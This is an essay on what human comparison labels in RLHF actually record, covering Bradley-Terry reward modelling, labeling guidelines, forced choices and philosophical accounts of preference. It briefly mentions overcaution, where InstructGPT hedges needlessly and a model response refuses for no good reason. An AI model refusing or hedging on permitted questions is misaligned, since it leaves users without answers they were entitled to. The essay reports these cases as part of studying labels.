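# What human comparison labels record: evaluations, forced choices, predictions of others, or the application of guidelines

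## How a comparison label is made and how a reward model uses it

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. This gives it wide abilities but no settled tendency to answer questions well, so developers train it further on human judgments of its answers. These judgments are usually comparison labels, in which a person, called the labeler, marks one of two responses to the same prompt as better. The people who set up the task and train the model on the results are called the designers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides its simplest form into four steps. First, people rank a model's outputs. Second, designers combine the rankings where several people judged the same output. Third, a reward model learns from the result to give any response a score. Fourth,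 reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring responses.

How designers use a comparison label is easier to describe than what the label records. A labeler may click on a response because she thinks it is better, because she has to choose something, because she expects other people to choose it, or because a written rule favours it.

### One labeling task

Designers rarely publish the instructions their labelers work from. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, is an exception. It released just over 40,000 comparisons with the guidelines given to the labelers.

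A labeler on that project sees a conversation that ends with a user's prompt, followed by two responses from different models. She rates each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. She may check facts with a search engine but may not consult an AI model. Then she compares the responses on a six-step scale that runs from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better" and has no step for a tie. If she considers them tied, she is supposed to slightly prefer the shorter one. She can also declare both responses invalid, but she is supposed to do so only for egregious failures. Last, she writes a sentence or two to justify her choice.

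Three to five labelers independently label each pair. The designers discard the pair if any labeler called both responses invalid. Otherwise they keep the three labels that agree most and discard the pair if those three span more than two points. They average the three labels, round to a whole number, and leave pairs that come out at zero out of the reward model's training. Each label used in training therefore summarizes three people's clicks.

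*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the labeling for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who each ranked four to nine responses at a time, and split every ranking into all its possible pairs (nine responses give 36). Because of cost, most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor. Labeling interfaces also differ. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, describes an early Anthropic interface with an eight-point scale and no midpoint, and a public evaluation site, Arena, that allows ties. Anthropic's designers reduced the eight points to a binary signal before training.

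*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard record of a comparison as four items: the prompt, the two responses, and a 0 or 1 for which response won. The record doesn't include the annotator's reason for the choice.

The written justifications in HelpSteer3-Preference carry some information about which features labelers noticed. But the guidelines prohibit first-person statements such as "I think that..." and require an opening sentence in a fixed form that names the better response, so a labeler reporting her own opinion and a labeler applying a rule she dislikes would write much the same thing. The conventional reward model trains only on the preference scores, not on the justifications.

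### From labels to scores

To turn marks into scores, designers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Under this assumption the chance that a labeler chooses A over B depends only on the difference between their scores. Write r(A) for the score of response A to a given prompt. Then

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half where d is zero. The reward model is itself a large language model, altered so that it outputs one number for a prompt and response. Training adjusts it to make the following loss small on average over the dataset:

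loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is large when the rejected response has the higher score, and it shrinks as the chosen response pulls ahead.

Suppose 100 labelers compare A and B, and 70 choose A. If d is the score gap r(A) − r(B), the average loss on this pair is −0.7 log σ(d) − 0.3 log(1 − σ(d)). Setting the derivative to zero gives σ(d) = 0.7, so the best-fitting gap is d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. An even split would give a gap of zero, and a 90% majority would give a gap of about 2.2. Adding ten points to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point separately, by shifting the scores until the demonstration answers written by labelers averaged zero.

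When each pair has only one label, as in most of InstructGPT's data, no pair can show a 70% split. Fitting one pair alone would push the gap up without limit. The reward model predicts something like 70% because it uses the same parameters for thousands of other pairs, including similar ones with the opposite label. The assumption also links different comparisons. If 70% of labelers choose A over B and 70% choose B over C, the gaps add up to about 1.69, so the model predicts that roughly 84% will choose A over C. If labelers in fact choose differently, the fitted gaps are a compromise between the observed rates.

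The method can work even if the reward model doesn't fit the labels very closely. Ouyang and colleagues report that their reward models correctly predicted the choices of labelers whose data was used in training 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other labelers 69.6% of the time. Two labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

### From scores to a language model's behaviour

Once the reward model is trained, the next stage needs no labelers. The language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The InstructGPT team used about 31,000 prompts at this stage, with no human labels. They also subtracted a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the starting model, because a language model trained only to maximize the score tends to produce responses that the reward model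 overrates.

Training against a reward model can have a large effect. When Wang and colleagues trained an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, against a reward model built from their English-language labels, its score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0. Another method, direct preference optimization, updates the language model on the labeled pairs without training a separate reward model. It needs the same comparison labels, so the uncertainty about what they record applies to it too.

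Since the scores stand in for the labelers, the language model can learn any regularity in the labels, whatever its origin. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the unpredictable factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging came partly from their own instructions, which asked labelers to reward epistemic humility. They did not test this, but it is plausible. If they are right, the model learned an instruction to labelers as though it were a fact about good answers.

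### Where designers still use human labels

Human comparison labels are now one source of training signal among several. In mathematics and programming, designers can often check an answer automatically and reward the model if it is right. They can also build comparison pairs without human labelers by prompting a model once with a constraint ("start each sentence with the letter g") and once without it, then marking the response that obeys the constraint as the better one. AI models also make many of the comparisons. Lambert says that many new projects use no human data because of its cost, and that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown outside the companies that train them.

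Human labels remain in use mostly for tasks where no program can check the answer. Wang and colleagues give the example of writing an engaging story, since a program can't verify its pace and plot. They also note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, which they took as a sign that the data was worth paying for. Lambert describes a professional market for such labels as of 2026, in which a contract of about $500,000 counts as small. Some products also show ordinary users two responses and ask which they prefer, though the companies might use those answers only to evaluate models, not to train them.

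Because of this division of labour, it matters whether a labeler gave her own view or followed a rule. Designers keep asking people about tone, tact and judgment, where the two can easily lead to different labels. If people mainly labeled arithmetic, the distinction would hardly matter, because both would usually lead to the correct sum.

### Four readings of the same mark

The Bradley-Terry formula converts choice frequencies into gaps between scores without identifying what produced the choices. An even split between A and B gives a fitted gap of zero, but it could come from labelers with firm and opposite convictions or from labelers who were not paying attention, whom Liu and colleagues model as flipping a coin. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about a single person. If she chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, one can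 reasonably call that a weak preference for A and train on it. But models of this family do not distinguish her from someone who has no preference at all, or from someone whose choices follow the order of presentation.

Ghafouri and colleagues grant that a label probably reflects a stable preference when one response is clearly better, but they doubt that it does in contested cases. Designers have also recognized this difficulty. Ouyang and colleagues described their labels as preferences shaped by the instructions, the setting of a paid job and who was asking. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies his textbook, Lambert still lists it as an open question whether labelers follow their instructions or their own values.

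A comparison label can be read in four ways. It may be the labeler's own evaluation, her sincere comparative judgment given everything she thinks relevant. It may be a forced choice, made because the task requires one, whether or not she thinks either response is better. It may be a prediction of what the designers, other labelers or users would choose. Or it may be an application of guidelines, a judgment about which response better satisfies written criteria, whatever she thinks of those criteria. More than one reading can apply to the same label. A labeler who studies the guidelines to guess what the designers would choose is both applying criteria and predicting a judgment.

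Suppose a user describes a business plan and asks whether it is good. Response A bluntly predicts that the business will fail, while Response B is warmer and hedges. The labeler thinks A is better but expects most other labelers to pick B. Her guideline against unhedged predictions also favours B. That guideline is invented, but HelpSteer3-Preference has a similar one, under which a response that addresses uncertainty should generally win when a question has no definite answer. If she had found the two responses hard to compare, she might have picked whichever came first on the screen.

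| If the label is... | she marks... | and the mark would change if... |
|---|---|---|
| her own evaluation | A | she came to think B the better response |
| a forced choice, in the varied case | whichever came first | the designers swapped the order |
| a prediction of other labelers' judgments | B | she learned that most of them pick A |
| guideline application | B | the designers reversed the guideline |

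Suppose the record shows B. That label could be a prediction, an application of the guidelines or, in the varied case with B on top, a forced choice. From a different labeler, who sincerely thinks a discouraged founder learns more from a gentle answer, it could also be her own evaluation. We can rule that out for this labeler only because the example tells us what she thinks, which a dataset would not. Designers who assumed that she considers B better would have her opinion backwards.

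The right-hand column of the table suggests that one might tell the readings apart by changing one condition, keeping the others fixed and seeing whether the label changes. A single stored label cannot provide that comparison, because it comes from one order of presentation, one set of guidelines and one state of the labeler's beliefs about other people. Whichever reading is true, a label of B enters the loss in the same way and raises B's score relative to A's by the same amount, and a dataset that mixes several kinds of label produces scores that mix them too.

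## The label as the labeler's own evaluation

Designers usually call comparison labels "preference data", which suggests the simplest of the four readings, that the labeler marked A because she thinks A is better. If this reading is right, the dataset records the labelers' opinions of answers, and the reward model estimates what they would think of answers they haven't seen. How often this reading could be right depends on what it takes to prefer one response to another.

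### Preference as total comparative evaluation

Philosophers of economics have worked on this question because economists also infer preferences from choices. In *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, the opening chapter of *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, Hausman (2012) distinguishes four meanings of "prefer". His dog prefers ground beef to dry food in the sense of enjoying it more. A politician prefers one policy to another in the sense of judging it superior. An affirmative action rule prefers some applicants in the sense of giving them a better chance, and the people who apply the rule need not like those applicants better or think more highly of them. A waiter who asks Jill whether she would prefer the soup or the salad only wants to know which one she chooses.

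A comparison label can be read as the labeler's own evaluation only if "prefer" means "judge superior." Hausman calls such a judgment partial if it ranks two things by one criterion, and total if it ranks them by every consideration the person thinks relevant. His example is Margaret Thatcher, who might object to public health care on ideological grounds and yet want to strengthen the National Health Service on political ones. Each of these is a partial evaluation, and she has a total one only once she has decided how to weigh them against each other.

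In everyday speech, a preference can leave out some of the considerations that influence a choice. Someone may say she would prefer to stay at home, then go to a meeting because she promised to. Hausman (2023) explains in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* that economists can't use the word this way, because they want preferences to determine choices once beliefs and constraints are given. If someone's preferences omitted a moral commitment that influences her, they would not determine what she does. He concludes that preferences in economics are, and ought to be, total comparative evaluations.

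Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, rejects both halves of that conclusion and holds that economics needs no explicit definition of preference. He may be right about economics, but the dispute matters less for labeling, because a total comparative evaluation is one thing a label might record whatever economists mean by "preference". "Total" here means only "not partial", so a labeler with a few minutes for each pair can form such an evaluation, even if it rests partly on whim or on ignorance of important facts.

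One of Hausman's arguments also applies to labels. *Taking Preferences Seriously*, Decancq's review of the book, quotes Hausman's discussion of the end of *Romeo and Juliet*. Romeo takes poison because he mistakenly believes Juliet is dead, not because he prefers death to eloping with her. If choices defined preferences, we would have to say that he did prefer death, since he could in fact have eloped. Decancq explains that Hausman distinguishes preferences among options from preferences among their properties and consequences, and that beliefs connect the two. A labeler's ranking of two responses likewise depends partly on what she wants from an answer and partly on what she believes about these two.

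### Four conditions on a label

A label records the labeler's own evaluation only if it is sincere, her own, comparative, and based on everything she thinks relevant. Each condition can fail in the business-plan example, where the labeler thinks the blunt Response A is better than the warmer, hedged Response B.

A label has to be sincere to record the labeler's own evaluation, meaning it has to come from what she thinks. It isn't sincere if she marks B to satisfy a guideline, or if she marks A only because A came first on the screen. In the second case, any match between the label and her opinion is luck.

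The opinion has to be *her own*, but it can originate with someone else. If the designers' training persuades her that forecasts should be hedged, she might now pick B for a friend even without a guideline. B would then be her own evaluation, because Hausman's definition doesn't restrict where an evaluation comes from. If she would return to A as soon as the guideline lapsed, B was never her view. After months of practice, even the labeler may find it hard to tell which is the case.

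The labeler's evaluation has to be comparative, meaning that she ranks the responses against each other. Thinking that A is accurate is not enough, because B may be accurate too. She may rank A first and still think both responses are poor. If she cannot rank them at all, she has no comparative evaluation to record, and her label is a forced choice.

A labeler's full evaluation is based on everything she thinks relevant, which may include whether the forecast is right, whether the founder will stop reading after the first sentence, and whether he is about to spend his family's savings. If she considered only accuracy because the form asked about it, her label is a partial evaluation. She doesn't have to be well informed. If A misjudges the size of the market and she fails to notice, a label of A is still her own evaluation, though a mistaken one.

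### Three judgments that "better" can express

A label can meet all four conditions and still leave designers unsure what the labeler judged. Hausman observes that we find out about preferences by asking people which option they would choose, which they like better, or which they think would be better. Someone reading an answer to a stranger's question may answer these three questions differently, so a label given in response to "which response is better?" could record any of at least three judgments.

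The labeler may mean that she would rather receive A, because she likes people to be direct with her and a hedged answer would irritate her. That preference is a fact about her as a reader, and it is close to what Hausman calls an enjoyment comparison.

She may mean that A would be better for this user. That judgment is about the founder, not her own tastes, so she needs beliefs about him, such as how much he has already spent and whether a blunt forecast would make him think again or stop listening. She has only his prompt to go on, so a labeler who enjoys bluntness could easily decide that this founder needs B.

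Or she may mean that A is better as business advice. She may think that good business advice commits to a verdict and gives reasons for it, whether or not it helps this founder.

One labeler can sincerely believe that she would rather receive A, that B would do the founder more good, and that A is the better piece of advice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example of how much the difference between such judgments can matter. Designers ask users whether they would personally enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. That answer is enough if the designers want to know what would please people now, but not if they want people's judgment with the law and the writers' claims taken into account, which they didn't ask for.

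Depending on the case, a reward model would learn the labelers' tastes, their guesses about strangers, or their standards for answers. Designers of a public assistant probably care most about what is good for users, but labelers have the least information about that. Labelers are better able to judge the quality of the answer itself, and this may be what most of them do.

### The argument that labels are goodness-of-a-kind judgments

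Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think so, and they draw a conclusion about how far a reward model can generalise. Their argument has four premises:

1. Designers put a standard into the question. They ask, for instance, how well a response follows the user's instructions or, in early work with simulated robots, how well the robot achieves its goal.
2. An answer to such a question is a goodness-of-a-kind judgment: the response is good as a response to instructions. The labeler has not judged it good overall, or good for the user's life as a whole.
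3. How people trade one value against another depends on the context. It is often clear how to weigh correctness against length in maths homework, or quality against cost in buying groceries, but neither trade-off tells us how to make the other.
4. A reward model fitted to these judgments learns the trade-offs that belonged to the context in which the labelers made them.

They conclude that such a reward model can guide behaviour within its context but is unlikely to generalise beyond it, and that it doesn't represent anyone's preferences across contexts. They also argue that RLHF is wrongly described as alignment with human preferences. They see the labels as evidence from which a model learns a standard such as helpfulness. In their view, the real target is that standard, which the affected parties should agree on.

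One can reply that a judgment may be limited to a role and still weigh everything relevant to that role. A member of a hiring panel who thinks one candidate is better for the job ignores which candidate she would rather have dinner with. But she weighs skill, honesty, the effect on colleagues and whatever else she thinks bears on the job, and the verdict is entirely hers. A labeler could judge assistants' answers in the same way, and her label would then be both a goodness-of-a-kind judgment and her own evaluation.

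This defence of the labeler's sincerity works, because nothing in the four premises implies that she marks a response she considers worse. But by Hausman's definition, her evaluation is still partial if she sets aside anything that would otherwise influence her. For example, she might think that her town needs more new businesses and that B would keep this one alive, but ignore this because it has nothing to do with good advice. How much she sets aside depends on the role she is judging. She excludes a great deal when judging summaries but much less when judging a general-purpose assistant, since by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' account a good assistant respects other people's interests and might refuse to help harm them. For such assistants, the answer she judges better may usually also be the one she considers better all things considered.

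The reply doesn't show that the labels generalise, because total evaluations depend on context too. Hausman points out that whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on how much dinner he has eaten, whether he is on a diet and whether the scoops might drip on his suit. Jack would have to rank complete states of the world to have a preference that held in every context. A reward model fitted to people's total evaluations of business advice would therefore also be an uncertain guide to advice about bereavement or medicine. The conclusion about generalisation looks right, but the dependence on context supports it much more than the premise about goodness of a kind does.

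How serious the problem is remains an empirical question. A reward model receives the prompt along with the response, so it has part of the context. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept rewards that vary with context as adequate for sufficiently limited systems. But a reward model can't adjust for facts about the user that the prompt leaves out.

### Anthropic's labelers in 2022

If labels ever recorded people's own evaluations, they most likely did so where designers gave the fewest rules. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic say that they mostly let their labelers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and that defining these words was not their goal. They did this because they expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit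 but hard to formalize, and writing a detailed rulebook would have required formalizing those intuitions first.

The labelers also wrote the prompts. In the helpfulness task, a labeler held an open-ended conversation with a model, asking it to answer questions, edit documents or discuss plans. At each step she saw two responses and chose the "more helpful and honest (i.e. better)" one. Because she was also the user, choosing the response she would rather receive was nearly the same as choosing the one that was better for the user. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that labelers' judgments are typically not their preferences as end users. That claim fits these labels less well than most, although a paid labeler who invents an editing request has less at stake than someone with a real letter to send.

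For the second task, which collected harmlessness data, Bai and colleagues asked labelers to provoke the model into harmful behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and to choose the *more* harmful response at each step. Labelers were still free to decide what counted as harmful. But if one response answers a slightly risky question well and the other refuses for no good reason, a labeler could sincerely mark the useful answer as more harmful and still think it the better answer overall. Training for harmlessness then penalises the response she prefers. Her label can be sincere and her own, but the task is designed to record only her view of which response is more harmful.

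The designers had to combine the labelers' partial evaluations. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on one of the two qualities did much worse than chance at judging the other. Models trained on a mixture learned to be helpful where appropriate and to encourage polite refusals of harmful requests. In Hausman's example, Thatcher has to settle the conflict between ideology and politics herself, but these labelers never had to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, because each task covered only one of them. The designers settled that conflict when they chose the mixture, so the combined reward model reflects their trade-off rather than the labelers'.

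This result also gives some support to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view on generalisation. However, the two sets of labels differed in the kind of conversation as well as in the criterion, and either difference could have caused some of the failure.

Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (2022) described how Anthropic researchers first trained models on human helpfulness labels alone, then used feedback from an AI model to make them harmless. The helpfulness labels, which still came from people, were the ones closest to answering an open question about which response is better.

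When labelers are free to interpret helpfulness, two who define it differently can both report exactly what they think and still choose different responses. Low agreement therefore doesn't count against the view that labels record labelers' own evaluations. High agreement wouldn't confirm that view either, since labelers who all follow the same rule also agree.

### What people say they want and what they reward

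Another way to test this reading is to ask people what they value in a response and then see whether they reward it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu did this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), using PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how important it was to them that an AI model be factual, helpful, safe, creative and so on. They then held a median of six conversations each. In each conversation, up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. These ratings imply a ranking of answers to the same prompt, although they are not comparison labels.

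The researchers measured twelve text features in 29,347 responses. They designed seven to approximate qualities in the survey, counting numbers and capitalized words for "factual and informative", for example. The survey had not asked about the other five. The researchers then estimated how many rating points were associated with each feature, comparing responses to the same prompt and adjusting for the other features, the response's position on the screen and the model that wrote it.

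| One standard deviation more of... | Did the survey ask about it? | Change in rating (points) |
|---|---|---|
| length | no | +5.56 |
| relevance to the prompt | yes, as helpfulness | +3.69 |
| refusals and AI disclaimers | no | −2.14 |
| lists and headings | no | +1.93 |
| cautions and caveats | yes, as safety | +0.05 |

These weights hardly varied with participants' stated priorities. When a participant gave a quality one standard deviation more priority, the text feature designed for it was worth only 0.09 points more to her on average (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25). Taken alone, this suggests that people don't reward the qualities they say they want.

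But most of the text features were poor measures of the qualities. The count of numbers and capitalized words was almost unrelated to how factual participants thought a response was, while length was more clearly related. So Chen and colleagues also measured each quality by how factual, safe or creative other participants had found the model's responses. On this measure, one standard deviation of priority corresponded to 0.93 points. When the researchers deliberately matched each priority with the wrong quality, the effect fell to −0.06. People who cared about creativity gave relatively high ratings to models that others found creative. The researchers don't rule out that part of the improvement comes from averaging over many people, which removes noise.

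The survey did not include a question about length, but participants' remarks about it also fitted their ratings. Those who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, and this held when the researchers used only earlier conversations.

The weights showed stable differences between people, as one would expect if the ratings express people's own views. Measured against each participant's own spread of ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between participants, so someone one standard deviation below the average barely rewarded length. But six conversations were too few to estimate any one person's weights well. A model with no personal information ordered 65.8% of unseen pairs correctly, and the most useful kind of personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points. Pooling everyone's ratings discards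 real differences between people, but designers could hardly have used those differences with histories this short.

A gap between stated priorities and ratings is weak evidence that the ratings are insincere. Suppose a participant puts factual accuracy first in the survey but gives her highest ratings to the longest answers. She may believe that the longer answers are more accurate. She may like detail for its own sake, which the survey gave her no chance to report. She may have exaggerated her concern for accuracy because it seemed respectable, in which case only the survey answer is insincere. Or she may be impressed by length without realizing it. In all four cases she gives the higher rating to the response she thinks is better.

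The last case does raise a problem for the own-evaluation reading, but with a different condition. If length moves her, her evaluation depends on something she would call irrelevant on reflection. Her own explanations may not reveal this. Chen and colleagues found that participants' reasons for a choice closely matched the qualities they said they perceived in the chosen response and were almost unrelated to its measured features. Participants reported both together after the conversation had ended, so the match could also arise because they were making sense of a choice they had already made. To detect insincerity, researchers would have to vary what a participant gains or loses by her answer and see whether the answer changes, and PRISM does not include this comparison.

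The participant who takes length as a sign of accuracy shows why sincere ratings are not enough for training. Her choice depends on a belief, as Romeo's did, and a reward model trained on her ratings learns to score longer answers higher without learning why she preferred them. A language model trained against those scores would be rewarded for a long answer full of errors, which she would have marked down if she had checked it.

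## The label as a forced choice

Many interfaces require a labeler to mark a response before she can continue, so she records a label whether or not she thinks one response is better. By contrast, a participant who gives her highest ratings to the longest answers does think that some answers are better than others.

### Choosing without ranking

A labeler can choose one response without judging it better than the other. In the business-plan example, where Response A is blunt and Response B is warm and hedged, she may think they are equally good. She may think A is better for its honesty and B for its tact, and have no way to weigh honesty against tact here. Or she may have no view at all, because the plan is about industrial solvents and she can't tell which forecast is sensible.

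A labeler who cannot rank two options can still reasonably choose one. The economist Amartya Sen discussed the old story of Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it could not decide which was better. The ass was waiting for a haystack it could rank at least as high as the other, but it only needed one that it did not rank lower, and either haystack met that condition. If a careful labeler in this position marks A, designers can infer that she didn't think B was better, but not that she thought A was better.

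Philosophers distinguish equality from incomparability with a small-improvement test, which Joseph Raz used as the mark of incommensurable values. Suppose a labeler can't decide between A and B, but agrees that A+, which is A with a typo corrected, is better than A. If she considered A and B equal, she should also judge A+ better than B. If she still can't decide between A+ and B, she did not consider A and B equal. The test does not distinguish incomparability from ignorance, because a labeler who knows nothing about solvents could also prefer A+ to A and be unable to choose between A+ and B. It can also mislead when a labeler judges quality only roughly and the improvement is too small to affect her comparison with a very different response.

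The Bradley-Terry model can represent two responses as equal, but it cannot represent the following pattern. Suppose A+ is A with a typo fixed, and 90% of labelers choose A+ over A, but they split evenly between A and B and between A+ and B. If A and B had equal scores and A+ scored 2.2 higher than A, the model would predict that 90% choose A+ over B, so no set of scores gives all three results. If labelers compare each pair equally often, the best fit puts A+ about 0.58 above B and A about 0.58 below it. The fitted model predicts that 76% choose A+ over A, 64% choose A+ over B, and 64% choose B over A. It therefore ranks B between A+ and A, although labelers showed no preference between B and either of them.

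### Choices that depend on the menu

Sen also gave examples in which a reasonable person's choice between two things depends on what else is available. A dinner guest who sees one apple left in the fruit basket politely takes nothing. If there are two apples, she takes one. Her choice between an apple and nothing has reversed, though she likes apples just as much. In another example, someone would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because he would learn something about his host from the offer of cocaine.

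A third response can inform a labeler in the same way. Suppose Response A confidently states a sales figure and Response B says that nobody knows the figure. She prefers A until she reads Response C, which states a different figure just as confidently. Now she doubts A and ranks B above it. If designers split rankings of several responses into pairs, as the InstructGPT team did, the dataset records her comparison of A and B without the response that changed her mind. Her choices are consistent if "A, when C contradicts it" is treated as a different option from A alone, but the reward model's training data doesn't include that distinction.

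Even when a labeler compares only two responses, each is part of the context in which the other is judged. A mediocre answer may look careful next to a reckless one but timid next to a good one.

### Picking a response without receiving it

Economists infer preferences from choices because people have a reason to choose carefully when they bear the consequences. Someone who orders soup has to pay for it and gets the soup she ordered. A labeler typically doesn't receive either response for her own use. If she compares two responses to a founder who wants advice about starting a business, she won't start the business, and her pay doesn't depend on whether the founder listens. The people who labeled Anthropic's helpfulness data in 2022 were a partial exception, because their conversation continued from the response they chose.

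The labeler's choice makes similar responses more likely after training, and many users may then receive them. If she cares about those users, she has a reason to choose well. But her label is one among thousands, and she never sees its effect. Like a voter in a large election, she won't suffer noticeably if she chooses carelessly.

If she does choose for the sake of the consequences, her label records which response she thinks the model should learn from. She might think B is the better answer for this founder but mark A because she believes models already flatter people too much. In Anthropic's harmlessness task, labelers marked the more harmful response, so anyone who assumed they wanted the model to learn from the responses they marked would get their wishes backwards.

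A labeler can still give a considered opinion about something she won't receive, as a baking contest judge does about cakes she won't take home. But because a careless choice has no consequences for the labeler, designers have less reason to assume that her choice reflects a ranking.

### Ties, "both bad" and degrees of preference

Designers decide whether a labeler who has no ranking can say so. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the predecessor of the NVIDIA dataset described earlier, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) did not let labelers call two responses equally good, because they wanted them to choose a side and look for small differences. As in the later dataset, the scale had six steps and no midpoint, plus a "Neither response is valid" option.

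Forcing a choice can work as intended, since a labeler who has to look again may find a difference she cares about. But a labeler who looks again and finds no difference still has to mark one response "slightly better", and her label is identical to one from a labeler who did find a difference.

The designers still ended up with ties, because they averaged the three most similar labels for each pair and rounded the result, as they did again in the later dataset. For example, labels of −1, −1 and 1, where 1 means that Response 2 is slightly better, average to −⅓, which rounds to zero. About 22% of pairs had a final label of zero and were not used in training.

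An explicit tie option is ambiguous too. A labeler may use it because the responses are equal, because she can't compare them, because she doesn't understand them, or because it is the quickest button. A tie also doesn't show whether she thought both were good or both were poor. The "neither" option solves only that last problem. It is useful because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between scores, so choosing the less bad of two terrible answers raises its relative score just as much as choosing the better of two good ones. Wang and colleagues excluded the "neither" labels, which avoids rewarding the less bad answer but also means the reward model gets no training signal that both were bad.

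Degrees of preference help in a different way. The team trained one reward model with the loss

loss = −m log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A pair with a strong preference therefore counts as much as three copies of a pair with a slight one. This model scored 92.7 on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, against 91.5 for a model trained on the direction of preference alone. So the reported strengths carry some information. They also limit the influence of forced choices, provided that labelers who have no ranking choose the lowest step.

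Response 2 won more often than Response 1 (41.6% to 36.5% of pairs), and the imbalance was clearest among slight preferences (18.5% to 14.8%). This pattern would appear if undecided labelers marked the response they had read last. But Response 2 also received the higher helpfulness rating more often (39.3% to 33.9%), so it may have been the better response more often. These figures are therefore weak evidence that labelers chose by position.

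### Ratings against comparisons

If labelers already rank the responses before they answer, rating each one separately should give the same order as comparing them directly. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 students on a graduate computer science course. The study used 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset, half from the helpfulness data and half from the harmlessness data. Each student rated the quality of 80 responses individually, from 1 to 5, and at a different time compared the same responses in 40 pairs, in a new order. Two students labeled each item. The instructions deliberately didn't define quality. In the comparisons, students could report no preference, and did so 20% of the time.

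In this study, comparisons were no more reliable than ratings, although designers often assume that they are more reliable. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two students' judgments of which response was better, if either was, had a kappa of 0.40 when they compared the responses and 0.38 when the researchers inferred the order from their ratings.

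A student's comparison matched her own two ratings 60% of the time. Most mismatches involved a tie in one format and a preference in the other, but in about 12% of cases she reversed her order. Only about a quarter of the pairs on which students disagreed sharply in one format also divided them sharply in the other.

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things. That is possible, but the study doesn't establish it, because no student did the same format twice. If a student would also have changed 40% of her answers when repeating the comparisons, the difference in format wouldn't explain the changes. There is also some evidence that the students had views of their own, since on the full dataset a student's comparisons matched her own ratings better (a kappa of 0.50) than they matched another student's comparisons (0.40).

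The HelpSteer2 data seem to favour comparisons over ratings. The labelers rated both responses and then compared them, and 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings still showed what Wang and colleagues call a consistent preference. They take this as support for the idea that comparisons separate responses more finely than a five-point scale does.

That is plausible, since two answers can both deserve a 3 without being equally good. But keeping only the three most similar labels can produce a consistent preference even when labelers have none. If labelers see no difference and flip a coin between the two "slightly better" options, at least three out of five must choose the same option, so the three most similar labels are always identical and the pair always shows a preference. With four labelers this happens 62.5% of the time, and with three it happens 25% of the time. The project used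 three to five labelers per pair, so coin flips alone could account for a figure near 45.5%. The same selection also inflates the reported agreement between labelers, which rose from a kappa of 0.489 to 0.843 after the team applied it and dropped the pairs where even the most similar labels were far apart.

Training results provide better evidence. A reward model trained first on the helpfulness ratings and then on the comparisons scored 93.7, compared with 93.0 for the ratings alone and 92.7 for the comparisons alone. The gain is small, but one wouldn't expect any if the comparisons added only random choices.

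### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions even when they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to labeling. They start from Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Such answers are called non-attitudes. Adding a "don't know" option can dramatically change the distribution of answers.

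Later psychologists described a less extreme case, the constructed preference, which a person forms while answering, based on whatever considerations stand out at that moment. For example, people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate, and they may choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. A constructed preference is a real evaluation while it lasts, so it can meet every condition for the labeler's own evaluation. Such preferences still pose a problem for designers, because the labeler might form the opposite one the next day.

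To find out how common such answers are, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had judged nearly the same thing twice. They searched PRISM, which Chen and colleagues also analysed, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They counted two ratings as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

| Dataset | Similar pairs with inconsistent ratings | Median person's share of inconsistent pairs |
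|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

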